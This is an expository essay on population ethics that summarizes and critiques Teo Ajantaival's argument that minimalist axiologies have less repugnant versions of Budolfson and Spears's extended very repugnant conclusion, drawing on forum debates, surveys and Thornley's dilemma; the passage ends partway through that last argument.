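# Teo Ajantaival's "Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant"

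## The claim that every theory of population ethics has repugnant implications

*Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant* (2022) is an essay in population ethics by Teo Ajantaival of the Center for Reducing Suffering. It appeared on the center's website and on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ajantaival revised it in 2024 as the fourth chapter of a book, *Minimalist Axiologies*. In the essay, he responds to the philosopher Mark Budolfson and the economist Dean Spears, who hold that every plausible theory of the value of populations has repugnant implications.

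Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes that differ in who exists and how many people exist. Climate policies and education subsidies can change both, so ranking such policies requires a population axiology, a theory of what makes one outcome better than another when the two contain different people. The simplest is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare. Average utilitarianism ranks them by that sum divided by the number of people. On the usual welfare scale, a life at zero is neutral, about as good for the person as a life with no experiences, and any life above zero is worth living.

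### Parfit's conclusion and Arrhenius's

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that total utilitarianism lets numbers make up for a low quality of life. It implies that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. If the ten billion live at +100, their total is a trillion, and more than a hundred trillion lives at +0.01 have a higher total. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion (RC), and for decades much of the field looked for a plausible axiology that avoids it.

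Average utilitarianism seems to avoid the RC, since 100 is a higher average than 0.01. But it also implies that adding a person with a good life, at nobody's expense, makes the world worse whenever that person's welfare is below the average. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proved in 1989 that any theory that avoids the RC must give up at least one of two other attractive principles, one of which is that extra lives worth living never make an outcome worse.

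A few philosophers replied that the RC is simply true. Gustaf Arrhenius made that reply harder to accept in *The very repugnant conclusion* (2003). The very repugnant conclusion (VRC), which he restated in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), adds terrible lives to the larger population. It is the claim that for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, there is some number of barely good lives such that the terrible and barely good lives together are better than the excellent ones. Total utilitarianism implies this too. On the figures above, a billion lives at −100 are acceptable as long as another ten trillion lives at +0.01 come with them. Somebody may well tolerate trillions of dull lives but reject adding terrible ones, so avoiding the VRC is a weaker demand than avoiding the RC. Arrhenius proved that no population axiology can satisfy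 even this weaker demand together with four other conditions.

### An unaffected base population

Both conclusions, as Parfit and Arrhenius stated them, compare two whole worlds that share no unaffected people. Budolfson and Spears criticized this framing in a 2018 working paper, *Why the Repugnant Conclusion Is Inescapable*, and in a version for economists, *Repugnant conclusions* (Spears and Budolfson 2021), published in *Social Choice and Welfare*. They point out that every actual choice leaves some people unaffected, because it cannot change the lives of those who have already died. (Partha Dasgupta had dismissed choices with an empty background as "Genesis problems", which are for God to face and not us.) So they allow a base population, a group whose lives are the same whichever option we take. They argue that if it is repugnant to choose a crowd of barely good lives over a smaller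 number of wonderful ones, it is still repugnant when some third group lived long ago.

With a base population in place, average utilitarianism loses its immunity. Suppose a million people already exist, each at −1,000, and there are two ways to add to them:

| Added to a million lives at −1,000 | New average |
|---|---|
| 10 lives at +100 | about −999.99 |
| 10 lives at −100 and a million lives at +0.01 | about −499.99 |

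Average utilitarianism ranks the second row as better because its average is higher. Adding ten excellent lives to a million miserable ones barely raises the average. Adding a million nearly neutral lives halves the average's distance from zero, and the ten terrible lives added with them barely change it.

Average utilitarianism also gives the bad ranking when everyone in the base population has a life worth living. If the base is a million people at +0.001, adding ten lives at +100 raises the average to about 0.002, while adding ten lives at −100 and ten million at +0.01 raises it to about 0.009. The case does require a base that is worse off than the barely good newcomers. If existing people already live well, and the excellent lives would be better still, then the excellent lives raise the average, the barely good ones lower it, and average utilitarianism gives the ranking most people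 want. Spears and Budolfson's definitions require only that some base produce the bad ranking, so average utilitarianism fails their test because of its worst cases.

Budolfson and Spears have an answer to the objection that total utilitarianism must still be worse because it needs no special base population. Suppose ten people exist at −10, and we can add either ten lives at +9 or ten thousand lives at one millionth. Adding the ten gives an average of −0.5 and adding the ten thousand gives about −0.01, so average utilitarianism favors the ten thousand. Total utilitarianism favors the ten good lives, which add 90 to the total rather than 0.01. Each theory therefore has repugnant cases that the other lacks. Bill Anglin noticed in 1977 that averaging sometimes leads to the RC, and Budolfson and Spears set out to prove that the problem is general.

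### The extended very repugnant conclusion

The definition still doesn't cover some axiologies, such as maximin, which ranks outcomes only by the welfare of the worst-off person. Under maximin, no number of barely good lives can make up for one terrible life. To cover such theories, the 2018 paper widens the definition again by letting the tiny benefits go to people who exist anyway. The new definition, which Ajantaival reprints in an appendix, starts from an ε-change, which either raises one person's welfare by ε or adds one new life at welfare ε, where ε is any small positive amount. An ε-change must be the only change that person receives, so nobody can accumulate many of them and end up much better off.

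The extended very repugnant conclusion (XVRC) then runs as follows, with *h* for a high level of welfare and *t* for a terrible one:

For any *n* > 0 lives at any level *h* > 0, any *m* ≥ 0 lives at any level *t* < 0, and any ε > 0, there is a number *k* of ε-changes and a base population, possibly empty, for which adding the *m* lives at *t* and making the *k* ε-changes is better than adding the *n* lives at *h*.

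The order of the quantifiers matters. A critic of the theory first decides how good the excellent lives are, how bad the terrible lives are and how small the benefit is, with no limit on how extreme these choices can be. Someone then picks the base and the number of benefits. An axiology implies the XVRC if, whatever the critic chose, some base and number of benefits would make the trade an improvement.

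The 2021 article contains related conditions under similar names. Its "unrestricted" repugnant and very repugnant conclusions are Parfit's and Arrhenius's with a base population allowed, and every tiny benefit in them is a new life. Its "extended very repugnant conclusion" also allows benefits to existing people, as the XVRC does, but the critic's numbers of excellent and terrible lives are minimums, which the person building the example may exceed. Below, XVRC means the 2018 definition.

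### The 2021 theorem and the moral

Spears and Budolfson's main theorem derives the unrestricted VRC from a few axioms. The ranking of populations must be complete, transitive and anonymous, meaning that it depends only on welfare levels and not on who has them. It must also satisfy one of two modest principles about perfectly equal populations: either a larger population at a higher positive level is better than a smaller one at a lower positive level, or any population of lives worth living is better than any population of lives below zero.

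The proof relies most on the remaining axiom, Aggregation. It applies when any group of people, whatever their welfare, is joined by enough others who all live at some level *x*. The mixed population must then rank above a population of the same size in which everyone lives at slightly less than *x*, and below one in which everyone lives at slightly more. A small enough minority therefore has almost no effect on the ranking. The proof uses this twice, much as in the example with the base at +0.001. First it makes the base so large that the excellent lives count for almost nothing. Then it adds so many lives at ε that the base and the terrible lives also count for almost nothing, and the whole population ranks about as well as one in which everyone lives at ε. Total, average and variable-value utilitarianism (a compromise that behaves like the total view for small populations and the average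 view for large ones) all satisfy the axioms, as do their prioritarian relatives, which give extra weight to the worse off.

A supporting result, Proposition 1, covers theories that reject Aggregation. It assumes only the half of that axiom that says an equal population at slightly more than *x* is better than the mixture, along with two standard conditions, continuity and the Pareto principle that raising someone's welfare while lowering nobody's is an improvement. Together these imply the 2021 version of the extended conclusion. For example, if the base contains one person who is worse off than anyone else in either option, then under maximin, raising that person by ε outweighs any number of new terrible lives and any number of forgone excellent ones. This happens because maximin ignores everyone else's welfare, not because many small benefits add up. Spears and Budolfson conclude more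 generally that, over an unbounded range of populations, a theory gives unwelcome results either by adding up tiny changes or by ignoring them.

Budolfson and Spears (2022) make a similar argument about lexical views, on which some goods take priority over any amount of others, in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*. On such a view, if opera is a higher good and potatoes and muzak are lower ones, one more minute of opera for a single well-off person can justify giving everyone else a life of nothing but severe intestinal pain.

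From all this the two authors infer that what no theory can avoid cannot count against any theory, or, in the words of the 2018 paper, "If repugnance cannot be avoided, then it should not be." If implying the RC in Parfit's form were enough to disqualify an axiology, they argue, then implying an equally repugnant version with a base population should be enough too. But every axiology on offer implies some such version, and it would be absurd to reject them all, so implying the RC disqualifies none of them.

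This is a strong argument against a pass-or-fail test. It is much weaker against someone who thinks repugnance comes in degrees, because even if every theory has bad implications, some may be less bad than others. Budolfson and Spears therefore need the unavoidable conclusions to be about as repugnant as the familiar ones, and they claim that they are. Ajantaival condenses the 2018 paper into three claims: that no leading welfarist axiology (one that ranks outcomes by individuals' welfare alone) avoids the VRC, that no other welfarist axiology in the literature avoids the XVRC, and that the XVRC is just as repugnant as the VRC. He mainly disputes the third.

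In 2021, 29 economists and philosophers, among them Zuber, Venkatesh, Spears, Budolfson, John Broome, Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, endorsed a milder version of the moral in a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agree, for different reasons, that avoiding the RC is not a necessary condition for a minimally adequate axiology. Some distrust intuitions about enormous numbers, some doubt that the huge population could ever be a real option, and some rely on the base-population argument. They take no position on whether avoiding the RC counts in a theory's favor. Their agreement also concerns only the RC, which involves no terrible lives, so someone could sign the statement and still think the VRC fatal to a theory.

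### Theories without positive welfare

Classical utilitarianism holds that pleasure is good in itself and suffering is bad in itself. It is an offsetting view, meaning that enough independent good can outweigh independent bad, even when they occur in different people's lives. This also applies within a single life, so a life that includes hours of torture has a welfare of +0.01 if its pleasures outweigh its suffering by that amount. Budolfson and Spears themselves remark that ε-changes of this "roller coaster" kind could require everyone in the chosen population to suffer terribly.

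Ajantaival (2021), in *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, defines minimalist views as those on which "better" means only the absence or reduction of independent bads, such as suffering. Ajantaival (2023), in *Varieties of minimalist moral views*, adds that these views deny the existence of independent goods to weigh against those bads. One example is antifrustrationism, which the philosopher Christoph Fehige defended in the 1990s. On this view, a frustrated preference is bad, but a satisfied one is no better than no preference at all. If the set of preferences is fixed, satisfying more of them is the same as frustrating fewer. The two can differ when a choice creates new preferences, as it does when it creates new people. A life with no frustration then has a value of zero, which is the highest value a life can have on this view.

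The XVRC, as Budolfson and Spears define it, does not strictly apply to minimalist views, because the definition refers to excellent lives above zero and lets an ε-change be a new life at ε, and minimalists recognize neither kind of life. Spears discussed this soon after the 2021 article came out, in *Spears & Budolfson, 'Repugnant conclusions'*, a thread that a user called Pablo opened on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2021. Spears first considered a negative utilitarianism that allows for happy lives but gives them no weight, and said that Proposition 1 covers it but the main theorem does not. However, the published proposition assumes the Pareto principle, which this view violates because it does not count making a happy person happier as an improvement. The view still implies the extended conclusion, because ten new lives at −100 add 1,000 units of suffering, and relieving slightly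 more than 100,000 existing sufferers by 0.01 each removes more than that.

Another commenter, Guillaume Chauvat, then described the minimalist version, on which lives of positive welfare cannot exist even in principle. Spears replied that the main theorem would still apply, but supposed that Chauvat would add "some sort of asterisk", because the populations in Parfit's comparison would be impossible. This is a large qualification, since the theorem's conclusion is about exactly those populations. Minimalists can still accept the part of the definition that involves a tiny improvement for someone who already exists, if it means slightly less suffering. Ajantaival uses such improvements to construct XVRCs for minimalist views, and argues that they are less repugnant than the VRC.

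## The 2021 exchange that shaped the essay

In the 2021 post, Ajantaival argued that minimalist views avoid both the repugnant conclusion and the very repugnant conclusion. If the barely good lives contain some suffering, a vast number of them is worse than a small population without suffering. If they contain no suffering, the two populations are equally good, because neither has anything wrong with it. In either case, adding terrible lives makes an outcome worse.

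The post also answered the complaint that such views make no life worth living. On Fehige's antifrustrationism, a fully satisfied year is as good for the person living it as a fully satisfied century, and better than a century in which one preference goes unmet. Ajantaival replied that these comparisons ignore people's effects on others. Someone who lives for a century can relieve a lot of other people's suffering, and minimalists count that in the life's favor. To isolate what remains in dispute, he asked readers to imagine creating a box that has no effect on anything outside it. On a minimalist view, creating the box can't make the world better, whatever happens inside.

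A long debate followed in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post's main critic raised several objections, and Ajantaival's answers became the starting point for the 2022 essay.

### Why the VRC seems repugnant

The critic thought that Ajantaival had confused two reactions. Someone can dislike the VRC without minding that happiness outweighs suffering, because the VRC also relies on trivial benefits adding up to something enormous. To separate the two, the critic offered a pair of choices:

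- a million great lives, or a million terrible lives together with a quadrillion great ones
- a thousand great lives, or a thousand terrible lives together with TREE(3) marginally good ones (TREE(3) is a finite number from combinatorics, far too large to write out)

The critic expected most people to find the second option easier to accept in the first choice than in the second, even though it contains a thousand times as many terrible lives there. If so, people mostly object to the "nickel and diming", and the VRC is evidence against a way of adding up welfare rather than against the idea that happiness has value. The critic added that minimalism does badly on the first choice because it rejects the trade no matter how many great lives come with each terrible one.

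A small table shows why the VRC alone can't settle this.

| Added in vast numbers | Without terrible lives | With terrible lives |
|---|---|---|
| Barely good lives | RC | VRC |
| Great lives | More great lives | The critic's first choice |

People who object only to trivial benefits adding up will reject the top row, and those who object only to happiness outweighing suffering will reject the right-hand column. The VRC is in both, so both groups reject it, but for different reasons.

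Some commenters did belong to the second group. One found Parfit's RC perfectly acceptable if the barely good lives contained no suffering, but found the VRC "horrible and borderline unacceptable" even if intensely happy lives replaced the barely good ones. Michael St Jules, another forum member, pointed out that the VRC differs from the RC only by adding severe suffering, so anyone who finds it much worse must also be reacting to the suffering.

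Ajantaival replied that people picture the wrong lives when they answer the critic's first choice. They imagine happy people like their friends, who help others and would be missed, but the case requires lives that have no effect on anyone else. He also doubted that people who lean toward classical utilitarianism would be untroubled by more hellish suffering than has ever existed on Earth when the alternative was a wonderful population with no hell in it.

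The critic's pair of questions is a good test, but the critic also supplied the answers. At most, it shows that aggregation explains much of many people's reaction. It can't show that suffering explains none of it, and the other commenters react differently.

### The pinprick objection

The critic objected to minimalism by arguing that if trivial benefits can add up, so can trivial harms. The counterexample, which the critic and the researcher Carl Shulman had both raised, applies to Archimedean minimalist views, on which enough small bads always outweigh a large one. A thousand lives at −100 contain 100,000 units of suffering, and so do ten million blissful lives with a single pinprick of −0.01 each. With any more blissful lives than that, these views imply that the thousand hellish lives are the better outcome. Under total utilitarianism, the blissful lives are far better. If each is worth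 +100 before the pinprick, ten million of them add up to almost a billion.

Total utilitarianism has a related problem when the bliss is missing. Thornley, in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, describes a negative analogue of the RC: for any population of awful lives, some far larger population of lives only just below zero is worse. On the same figures, total utilitarians must prefer a thousand lives at −100 to eleven million lives at −0.01. They add up small bads as Archimedean minimalists do. The two theories differ in the pinprick case only because total utilitarians also count the bliss, so the case tests whether bliss has value of its own as well as how to aggregate.

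Magnus Vinding replied in 2021 in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions*. He accepts that preferring the small hell is "unacceptably implausible" and considers this a good reason to reject Archimedean views. But he also gives a two-step defense of Archimedean minimalism for the sake of argument.

Vinding first asks what the pinprick is. A pinprick is a stimulus, and a very happy person might feel one and remain happy. If only negative overall states count as bad, there is nothing bad about someone's experience dropping from +100 to +99. The objection works only if some moment is bad overall, as in the sequence +100, +100, −1, +100, +100. Vinding thinks that this makes the minimalist verdict a little less absurd, especially for people who regard each moment of consciousness as a separate person, because on that theory the near-perfect paradise contains millions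 of victims.

Second, he gives total utilitarians a matching case, which he calls "Creating Hell to Please the Blissful". Everyone in a vast utopia is at maximum bliss except for one moment that is slightly less blissful. Suppose perfecting this moment is worth 0.01 to each person. Once the utopia has more than ten million members, total utilitarianism implies that it is better to add a thousand lives at −100 if perfecting the moment requires it. Vinding finds this worse than the pinprick verdict, because nobody in this utopia was suffering, whereas replacing the near-perfect paradise with a small hell in the pinprick case at least reduces total misery.

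The first step narrows the objection without removing it, since a critic can specify a moment that is bad overall. The second step shows that Archimedean offsetting views have an ugly implication too, but the comparison doesn't clearly favor minimalists. In both cases the alternative is a nearly perfect world. The total utilitarian ends up with a perfect utopia and a thousand hellish lives, while the minimalist ends up with only the thousand hellish lives. Vinding's ranking is plausible only if removing ten million slight pains is a much better reason for creating a hell than adding ten million slight pleasures, and if losing the bliss matters little.

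The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a version in which the same people exist in both outcomes, and the Center for Reducing Suffering quotes it in a separate reply. In the first outcome, everyone has a blissful life with a little pain. In the second, one person suffers a century of torture and everyone else has a century of neither pleasure nor pain. Given a large enough population, negative utilitarianism implies that the second outcome is better. Gustafsson notes that the first outcome is more equal, contains less torture, and is what everyone would strongly prefer for themselves. This makes it harder to defend the verdict as a way of helping victims, because the supposed victims of the slight pain would rather keep their lives as they are. The center first replies that the case does not affect every version of negative utilitarianism.

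### Lexical priority and its costs

The versions that avoid this conclusion are lexical. If suffering worse than −50 takes priority over any amount of milder suffering, then a thousand lives at −100 are worse than any number of pinpricks, and the hell is worse than the near-perfect paradise. Vinding and Ajantaival both favor lexical views.

The standard objection to lexical thresholds is a sequence of small steps. It starts with one person in torture at −100 and compares this with 100,000 people at −99, which seems worse. Ten billion people at −98 seems worse still, and so on, with slightly milder pain and 100,000 times as many sufferers at each step. After 99 steps the pain is at −1 and the number of sufferers has 496 digits. If every step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then enough mild pain is worse than torture. Defenders of a lexical view have to say that one of the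 steps doesn't make things worse, although the pain is nearly the same before and after it. In *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, a blog post that appeared on the forum in December 2021, Bentham's Bulldog makes an objection of this type the main case against lexical thresholds.

In the comments, Ajantaival said that lexical views don't need an abrupt threshold, and that any threshold needn't be arbitrary. It might separate suffering that a person could consent to from suffering that nobody could. That would explain why the threshold matters, but the threshold would still have to fall somewhere on the sequence.

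Lexical views also have a problem with risk. If extreme suffering outranks all mild suffering, then even a tiny chance of extreme suffering seems to outrank all mild suffering too. Ajantaival largely accepted this, and said that in practice pinpricks may not matter unless they make extreme suffering more likely. St Jules considered it a drawback that lexical views often end up giving no weight to lesser values.

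Lexical priority also doesn't help with the simplest pinprick case, which involves no hell. In a forum exchange listed in *All of Teo Ajantaival's Comments + Replies*, the philosopher Richard Chappell described a blissful, causally isolated world in which one person once stubs a toe. He argued that if there are no positive goods, it would be wrong to let this world exist. On the minimalist view, nothing in it can outweigh the stubbed toe. Minimalists can deny that the moment was bad overall, as Vinding does with the pinprick, or say that intuitions about causally isolated worlds are unreliable. Otherwise they have to accept that an empty world would be better.

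### The demand for a like-for-like comparison

The critic expected Ajantaival to turn to lexical views, and objected in advance that if minimalists may use thresholds to escape the pinprick case, total utilitarians may use them to escape the VRC. The critic proposed "lexical threshold total utilitarianism", which gives values and disvalues below some size a lower priority than anything above it. With a threshold of 10, no number of lives at +0.01 can make up for a life at −100, but enough lives at +100 can. This view avoids both the RC and the VRC and still lets substantial happiness outweigh suffering. The critic said it would be unfair to compare minimalism with thresholds to total utilitarianism without them.

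Ajantaival agreed to compare like with like in a forthcoming post, which became the 2022 essay, and asked for specific views to include. But he doubted the two thresholds were equally plausible. He said many people think nothing can make up for torture, but he had never seen anyone defend the reverse view, that some happiness is so great it makes up for any amount of suffering.

This reply misses part of the proposal. The critic's view does not need that kind of happiness, because it only stops trivial goods from adding up to important ones. The view also implies that one person's gain above the threshold can justify mild pain for everyone else, a problem that Budolfson and Spears found in the opera example and that Ajantaival did not mention.

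The threshold doesn't protect total utilitarianism from the XVRC either. On one version of the view, lives less than 10 from zero only break ties. Suppose that many people already live at 9.995 and that an ε-change is worth 0.01. Each change lifts someone to 10.005, where the whole life counts toward the part of the total that has priority. Two hundred such changes add 2,001 to that part, enough to justify both adding ten lives at −100 and giving up ten lives at +100. The critic pointed out that lexical minimalist views have XVRCs of their own, and Ajantaival agreed. Thresholds therefore don't let either side avoid repugnant conclusions, and the remaining question is whose are worse.

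Ajantaival also challenged the forum to name non-arbitrary views that avoid the VRC. St Jules replied on Ajantaival's comments page that average utilitarianism and maximin, among others, avoid the original version, which has no base population. For the extended version, he suggested a different type of principle, such as T. M. Scanlon's, on which a greater burden for one person matters more than any number of lesser burdens for others. "Limited aggregation" is a softer variant that adds up burdens only when they are similar enough in severity. These principles are based on comparing what each person stands to lose, so they block trades of torture for tiny benefits even without minimalism.

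### The charge of begging the question

Ajantaival answered that minimalist XVRCs are milder than those of offsetting views. Under a minimalist view, accepting terrible lives in exchange for many tiny improvements still reduces total suffering. On the lexical version, each repetition of the trade reduces both the amount and the intensity of the suffering that remains. Under an offsetting view, each repetition of the corresponding trade increases suffering.

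The critic replied that this mostly restates minimalism, writing that "Conditional on minimalist intuitions, minimalism has no truly counter-intuitive results". The argument assumes that tiny reductions in misery are important and tiny gains in happiness are worthless, which is what the other side denies. A total utilitarian could just as well call the VRC the milder conclusion because it contains more happiness.

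Ajantaival denied that he was assuming his conclusion. He said he was predicting the judgment of people in general, including those who give happiness some value. He expected them to find it worse to create extreme suffering for mild pleasures that relieve nobody than to create it to relieve a vast number of mild discomforts. He cited *Moral Uncertainty*, in which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord maintain that no reasonable moral view makes relieving suffering less important than promoting happiness.

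The prediction isn't open to the charge of circularity, since someone who thinks happiness is valuable could agree with it. But it supports a weaker claim than minimalism. A total utilitarian who gives suffering a hundred times as much weight as happiness could also agree, and would still accept the VRC if it had a hundred times as many barely good lives to make up for the terrible ones as equal weighting would require.

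### Evidence on ordinary intuitions

Ajantaival offered two surveys in support. One was a 2017 online survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, in which more than 14,000 people answered a question about the ideal aim of a future civilization. "Minimizing suffering" was the most popular choice by a large margin, ahead of "maximizing positive experiences". Ajantaival added that most of those who chose it were probably not suffering at the time. But people can rank one goal above another and still value both. The question also left out how much happiness a civilization would have to give up, and whether an empty world would be a good way to reach the goal.

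The other was a small survey on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short paid tasks. More than 40 percent of respondents said they would refuse a minute of extreme suffering for any number of extra happy years. This is closer to the dispute because it directly tests whether people think happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. But it concerns trades within one's own life, and people may refuse simply because they fear the minute of suffering. It also doesn't show whether the happy years would be worth having without the suffering.

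In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Lucius Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments about whole populations, with 5,776 participants. On average, participants thought a population needs more happy than unhappy people to be good overall, which fits Ajantaival's view that suffering weighs more. But they also thought it good to create new happy people, which every minimalist view denies when those people affect nobody else.

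Participants also tended to prefer populations with higher average welfare, and even to judge it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. They gave more weight to total welfare when the experimenters prompted them to reflect. These results complicate any appeal to intuition, because ordinary intuitions can favor a trade that philosophers on both sides of this debate find repugnant, and can shift after a little thought.

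None of these studies tested Ajantaival's prediction. A direct test would describe two trades that create the same number of terrible lives. One would end a mild discomfort for a vast number of people, and the other would give the same number of contented people a little extra pleasure. Participants would say which trade is worse, and if Ajantaival is right, most would choose the one that adds pleasure.

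## The 2022 essay's comparison of views

Ajantaival takes Budolfson and Spears's three claims in turn. In response to the claim that no leading welfarist axiology avoids the VRC, he points out that "leading" means commonly held among axiologists. Few axiologists hold minimalist views, although philosophers from Arthur Schopenhauer to Christoph Fehige have defended views of this kind. This doesn't refute the claim, but it means the claim doesn't cover minimalist views, which avoid the VRC, as he had argued in 2021.

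Ajantaival largely concedes that no other welfarist axiology avoids the XVRC. The original definition requires positive welfare, but he broadens it so that an ε-change can be any slight reduction in suffering, craving or frustration. Minimalist views then have XVRCs too, a point he credits to Michael St Jules.

That leaves the claim that the XVRC is just as repugnant as the VRC. To test it, Ajantaival constructs matching XVRCs for offsetting and minimalist views under three assumptions about how welfare adds up. (For the 2024 revision he added cross-references to the book's other chapters and at least one newer source, Jonathan Leighton's *The Tango of Ethics*.)

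### XVRCs on Archimedean views

Suppose we can either add 1,000 lives at +100, or add 1,000 lives at −100 and give many existing people +0.01 each. The excellent lives add 100,000 units and the terrible ones subtract 100,000, so the small gains must total more than 200,000 to make the second option better. On an Archimedean offsetting view, it is better once more than 20 million people receive them. If the recipients were already extremely happy, this is "creating hell to please the blissful", the case Ajantaival takes from Vinding.

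On an Archimedean minimalist view, the small gains must relieve someone's suffering. The 1,000 lives at −100 are acceptable if this relieves more than 10 million existing sufferers by 0.01 each. With 11 million sufferers, for example, total suffering falls by 10,000 units. In the offsetting trade, if the 20 million people were already happy, their gains relieve no suffering, so total suffering rises by 100,000 units.

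Archimedean minimalists, like total utilitarians, also face the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. This is the negative analogue of the RC: enough lives with welfare just below zero are worse than any given population in agony.

### XVRCs on lexical views

To illustrate a lexical view with a sharp threshold, Ajantaival imagines a breaking point at which suffering becomes unbearable. On this view, keeping someone from passing that point matters more than preventing any amount of suffering short of it. If the breaking point is −50, a minimalist version implies that adding a trillion lives at −49 is an improvement if it moves one person from −51 to −49.

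The matching offsetting view also has a threshold for goods, say at +50. Only pleasure above that level can make up for unbearable suffering, and only if there is enough of it. On this view, adding any number of lives of unbearable suffering is an improvement if enough people each get a moment at +51 instead of +49.

Unbearableness may come in degrees, so Ajantaival also considers thresholds without a sharp break. Suppose that suffering milder than −40 is wholly bearable, suffering worse than −60 is wholly unbearable, and anything between is a mixture. No amount of wholly bearable suffering is then worse than one instance of wholly unbearable suffering, but between −40 and −60 small differences can add up in the Archimedean way. The minimalist view accepts a trillion lives at −39 to prevent one at −61. The offsetting view accepts any number of unbearable lives if enough other lives each gain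 one experience of a higher good.

### Three sources of repugnance

Ajantaival then asks what makes these conclusions repugnant. One source is creating unbearable suffering for some people so that others can have non-relieving goods. Only the offsetting XVRCs involve this, and Ajantaival finds it more frivolous than creating suffering to relieve suffering. Vinding, in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, adds that people who think pleasure can outweigh suffering rarely explain what justifies this view.

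Another source is rollercoaster lives. On an Archimedean offsetting view, the +0.01 that each of the 20 million people receives could consist of 100 units of extra suffering and 100.01 units of extra pleasure, in which case the trade would add more than two billion units of suffering. Such a view even allows a VRC within one life, since slightly more than 10,000 days at +0.01, or about 27 years, would be enough to offset one day at −100. Minimalists reject the "good minus bad" sums behind these cases.

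The remaining source of repugnance is adding unbearable suffering for the sake of trivial changes. Archimedean views have this problem, whether they are minimalist or offsetting. Ajantaival thinks lexical offsetting views have it too, because the briefest possible moment of a higher pleasure, such as a fraction of a second of Mozart, still seems trivial. Lexical minimalist views avoid it because they add unbearable suffering only to prevent more of it.

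### Why the essay does not count non-creation

The VRC and the original XVRC also involve giving up excellent lives. Ajantaival gives four reasons for not counting this as a source of repugnance:

- Descriptions such as "flourishing" or "full of love and accomplishment" bring to mind people who are good for others, and population axiology asks us to ignore those effects.
- To ignore them properly, we should imagine happy lives that never affect anyone else. We should also imagine that nobody will learn what we chose and that we will forget it ourselves.
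- If only experiences matter, someone would have to find an experience that is a true positive counterpart to suffering. Ajantaival doubts that one exists, because states that seem positive may just be closer to being completely untroubled.
- If preferences matter, creating a preference and then satisfying it gains nothing. In 1980 Peter Singer compared this to entering a debit in a ledger and then canceling it, although he has since moved toward classical utilitarianism.

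The first two reasons are good advice for anyone who consults their intuitions, but they don't determine the result. Someone can picture a happy, isolated life, taking every precaution about secrecy and memory, and still think it a loss if that life never exists. The other two are arguments for minimalism itself, so they give a reason to leave non-creation out only to readers who already agree that happy lives have no value of their own.

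### What the tables show

Ajantaival lists the implications in three tables, one for each assumption about aggregation. Combined, they look like this:

| Conclusion | Offsetting | Minimalist |
|---|---|---|
| *Archimedean views* | | |
| VRC | yes | no |
| Adding terrible lives for tiny gains in welfare | yes | no |
| Creating hell to please the blissful | yes | no |
| Adding terrible lives for tiny reductions in suffering | yes | yes |
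| Reverse Repugnant Conclusion | yes | yes |
| *Lexical views, sharp or not* | | |
| Adding bearable suffering to reduce unbearable suffering | yes | yes |
| Adding unbearable suffering to create higher goods | yes | no |
| *Rollercoaster versions of all of these* | yes | no |

He concludes that offsetting views have every repugnant implication that minimalist views have, plus others. Budolfson and Spears are therefore right that the XVRC is as repugnant as the VRC on offsetting views, but wrong about at least some minimalist views. He calls this a strong point in favor of minimalism, whatever one thinks about aggregation.

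The subset claim is correct for the listed conclusions. This is unsurprising, because an offsetting view ranks outcomes that contain only bads just as the matching minimalist view does. The two views can disagree only when an outcome contains something that one of them considers good, and some of those disagreements count against minimalism.

Suppose that the 1,000 lives at −100 come with relief of 0.01 for each of 15 million sufferers, and the alternative is again 1,000 lives at +100. The relief is worth 150,000 units, so the terrible lives and the relief together have a net value of 50,000. A total utilitarian still chooses the excellent lives, which are worth 100,000. An Archimedean minimalist gives the excellent lives no value and chooses the terrible lives with the relief. Both theories accept such a trade if enough people benefit, but the minimalist requires only half as much relief.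 Someone who counts non-creation as a loss will find the minimalist's verdict worse than the total utilitarian's.

The tables also omit the pinprick case, a version of the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion in which an Archimedean minimalist prefers a small hell to a vast and nearly perfect paradise. On a minimalist view, a blissful life with one pinprick is just below zero, so the vast population of slightly bad lives can consist entirely of blissful people. Ajantaival gives the rollercoaster version of each conclusion its own row, but not these blissful versions, which only minimalist views imply.

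With that row added, neither list contains the other. If minimalist views shared all their bad implications with offsetting views, as the subset claim has it, they would compare favorably however bad each implication was, and Ajantaival wouldn't have to weigh any of them. Since each side has some of its own, we have to decide which are worse, and we can't do that by counting entries. The Archimedean table has 15 entries for offsetting views and two for minimalist ones, but ten of the 15 are rollercoaster or single-life VRC versions of the other five. A critic could fairly treat those ten as one problem.

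Ajantaival concedes in a note that the XVRCs of Archimedean minimalism, though milder than the VRC, may still strike people as "quite repugnant", because they accept unbearable suffering in exchange for trivial changes. He suggests lexical views as a way to avoid this. But his list of sources of repugnance favors the sharp version of those views, since it includes trivial changes only when they are traded for *unbearable* suffering. It therefore excludes adding a trillion lives at −49 to move one person from −51 to −49, although this seems repugnant for much the same reason. In his summary, he singles out two minimalist XVRCs as less repugnant than the VRC, the Archimedean one and the one without a sharp threshold.

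### Thornley's dilemma

So minimalism looks best in its lexical form, and Ajantaival (2024) says his own view gives priority to preventing unbearable suffering. The sequence objection from the 2021 debate applies to such views. If the lives get slightly milder at each step, then on these views it cannot be true at every step that enough of the milder lives would be worse than the lives before them. Thornley turns this into a dilemma in which a step can be as small as one second less of pain.

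Thornley assumes separability, the principle that unaffected people make no difference to a comparison. Given this principle, if a million of the better lives were worse than one of the worse lives, two million would be worse than two, and so on without limit, and the pattern would hold. So at the step where the pattern fails, no number of the better lives is worse than even one of the worse lives.

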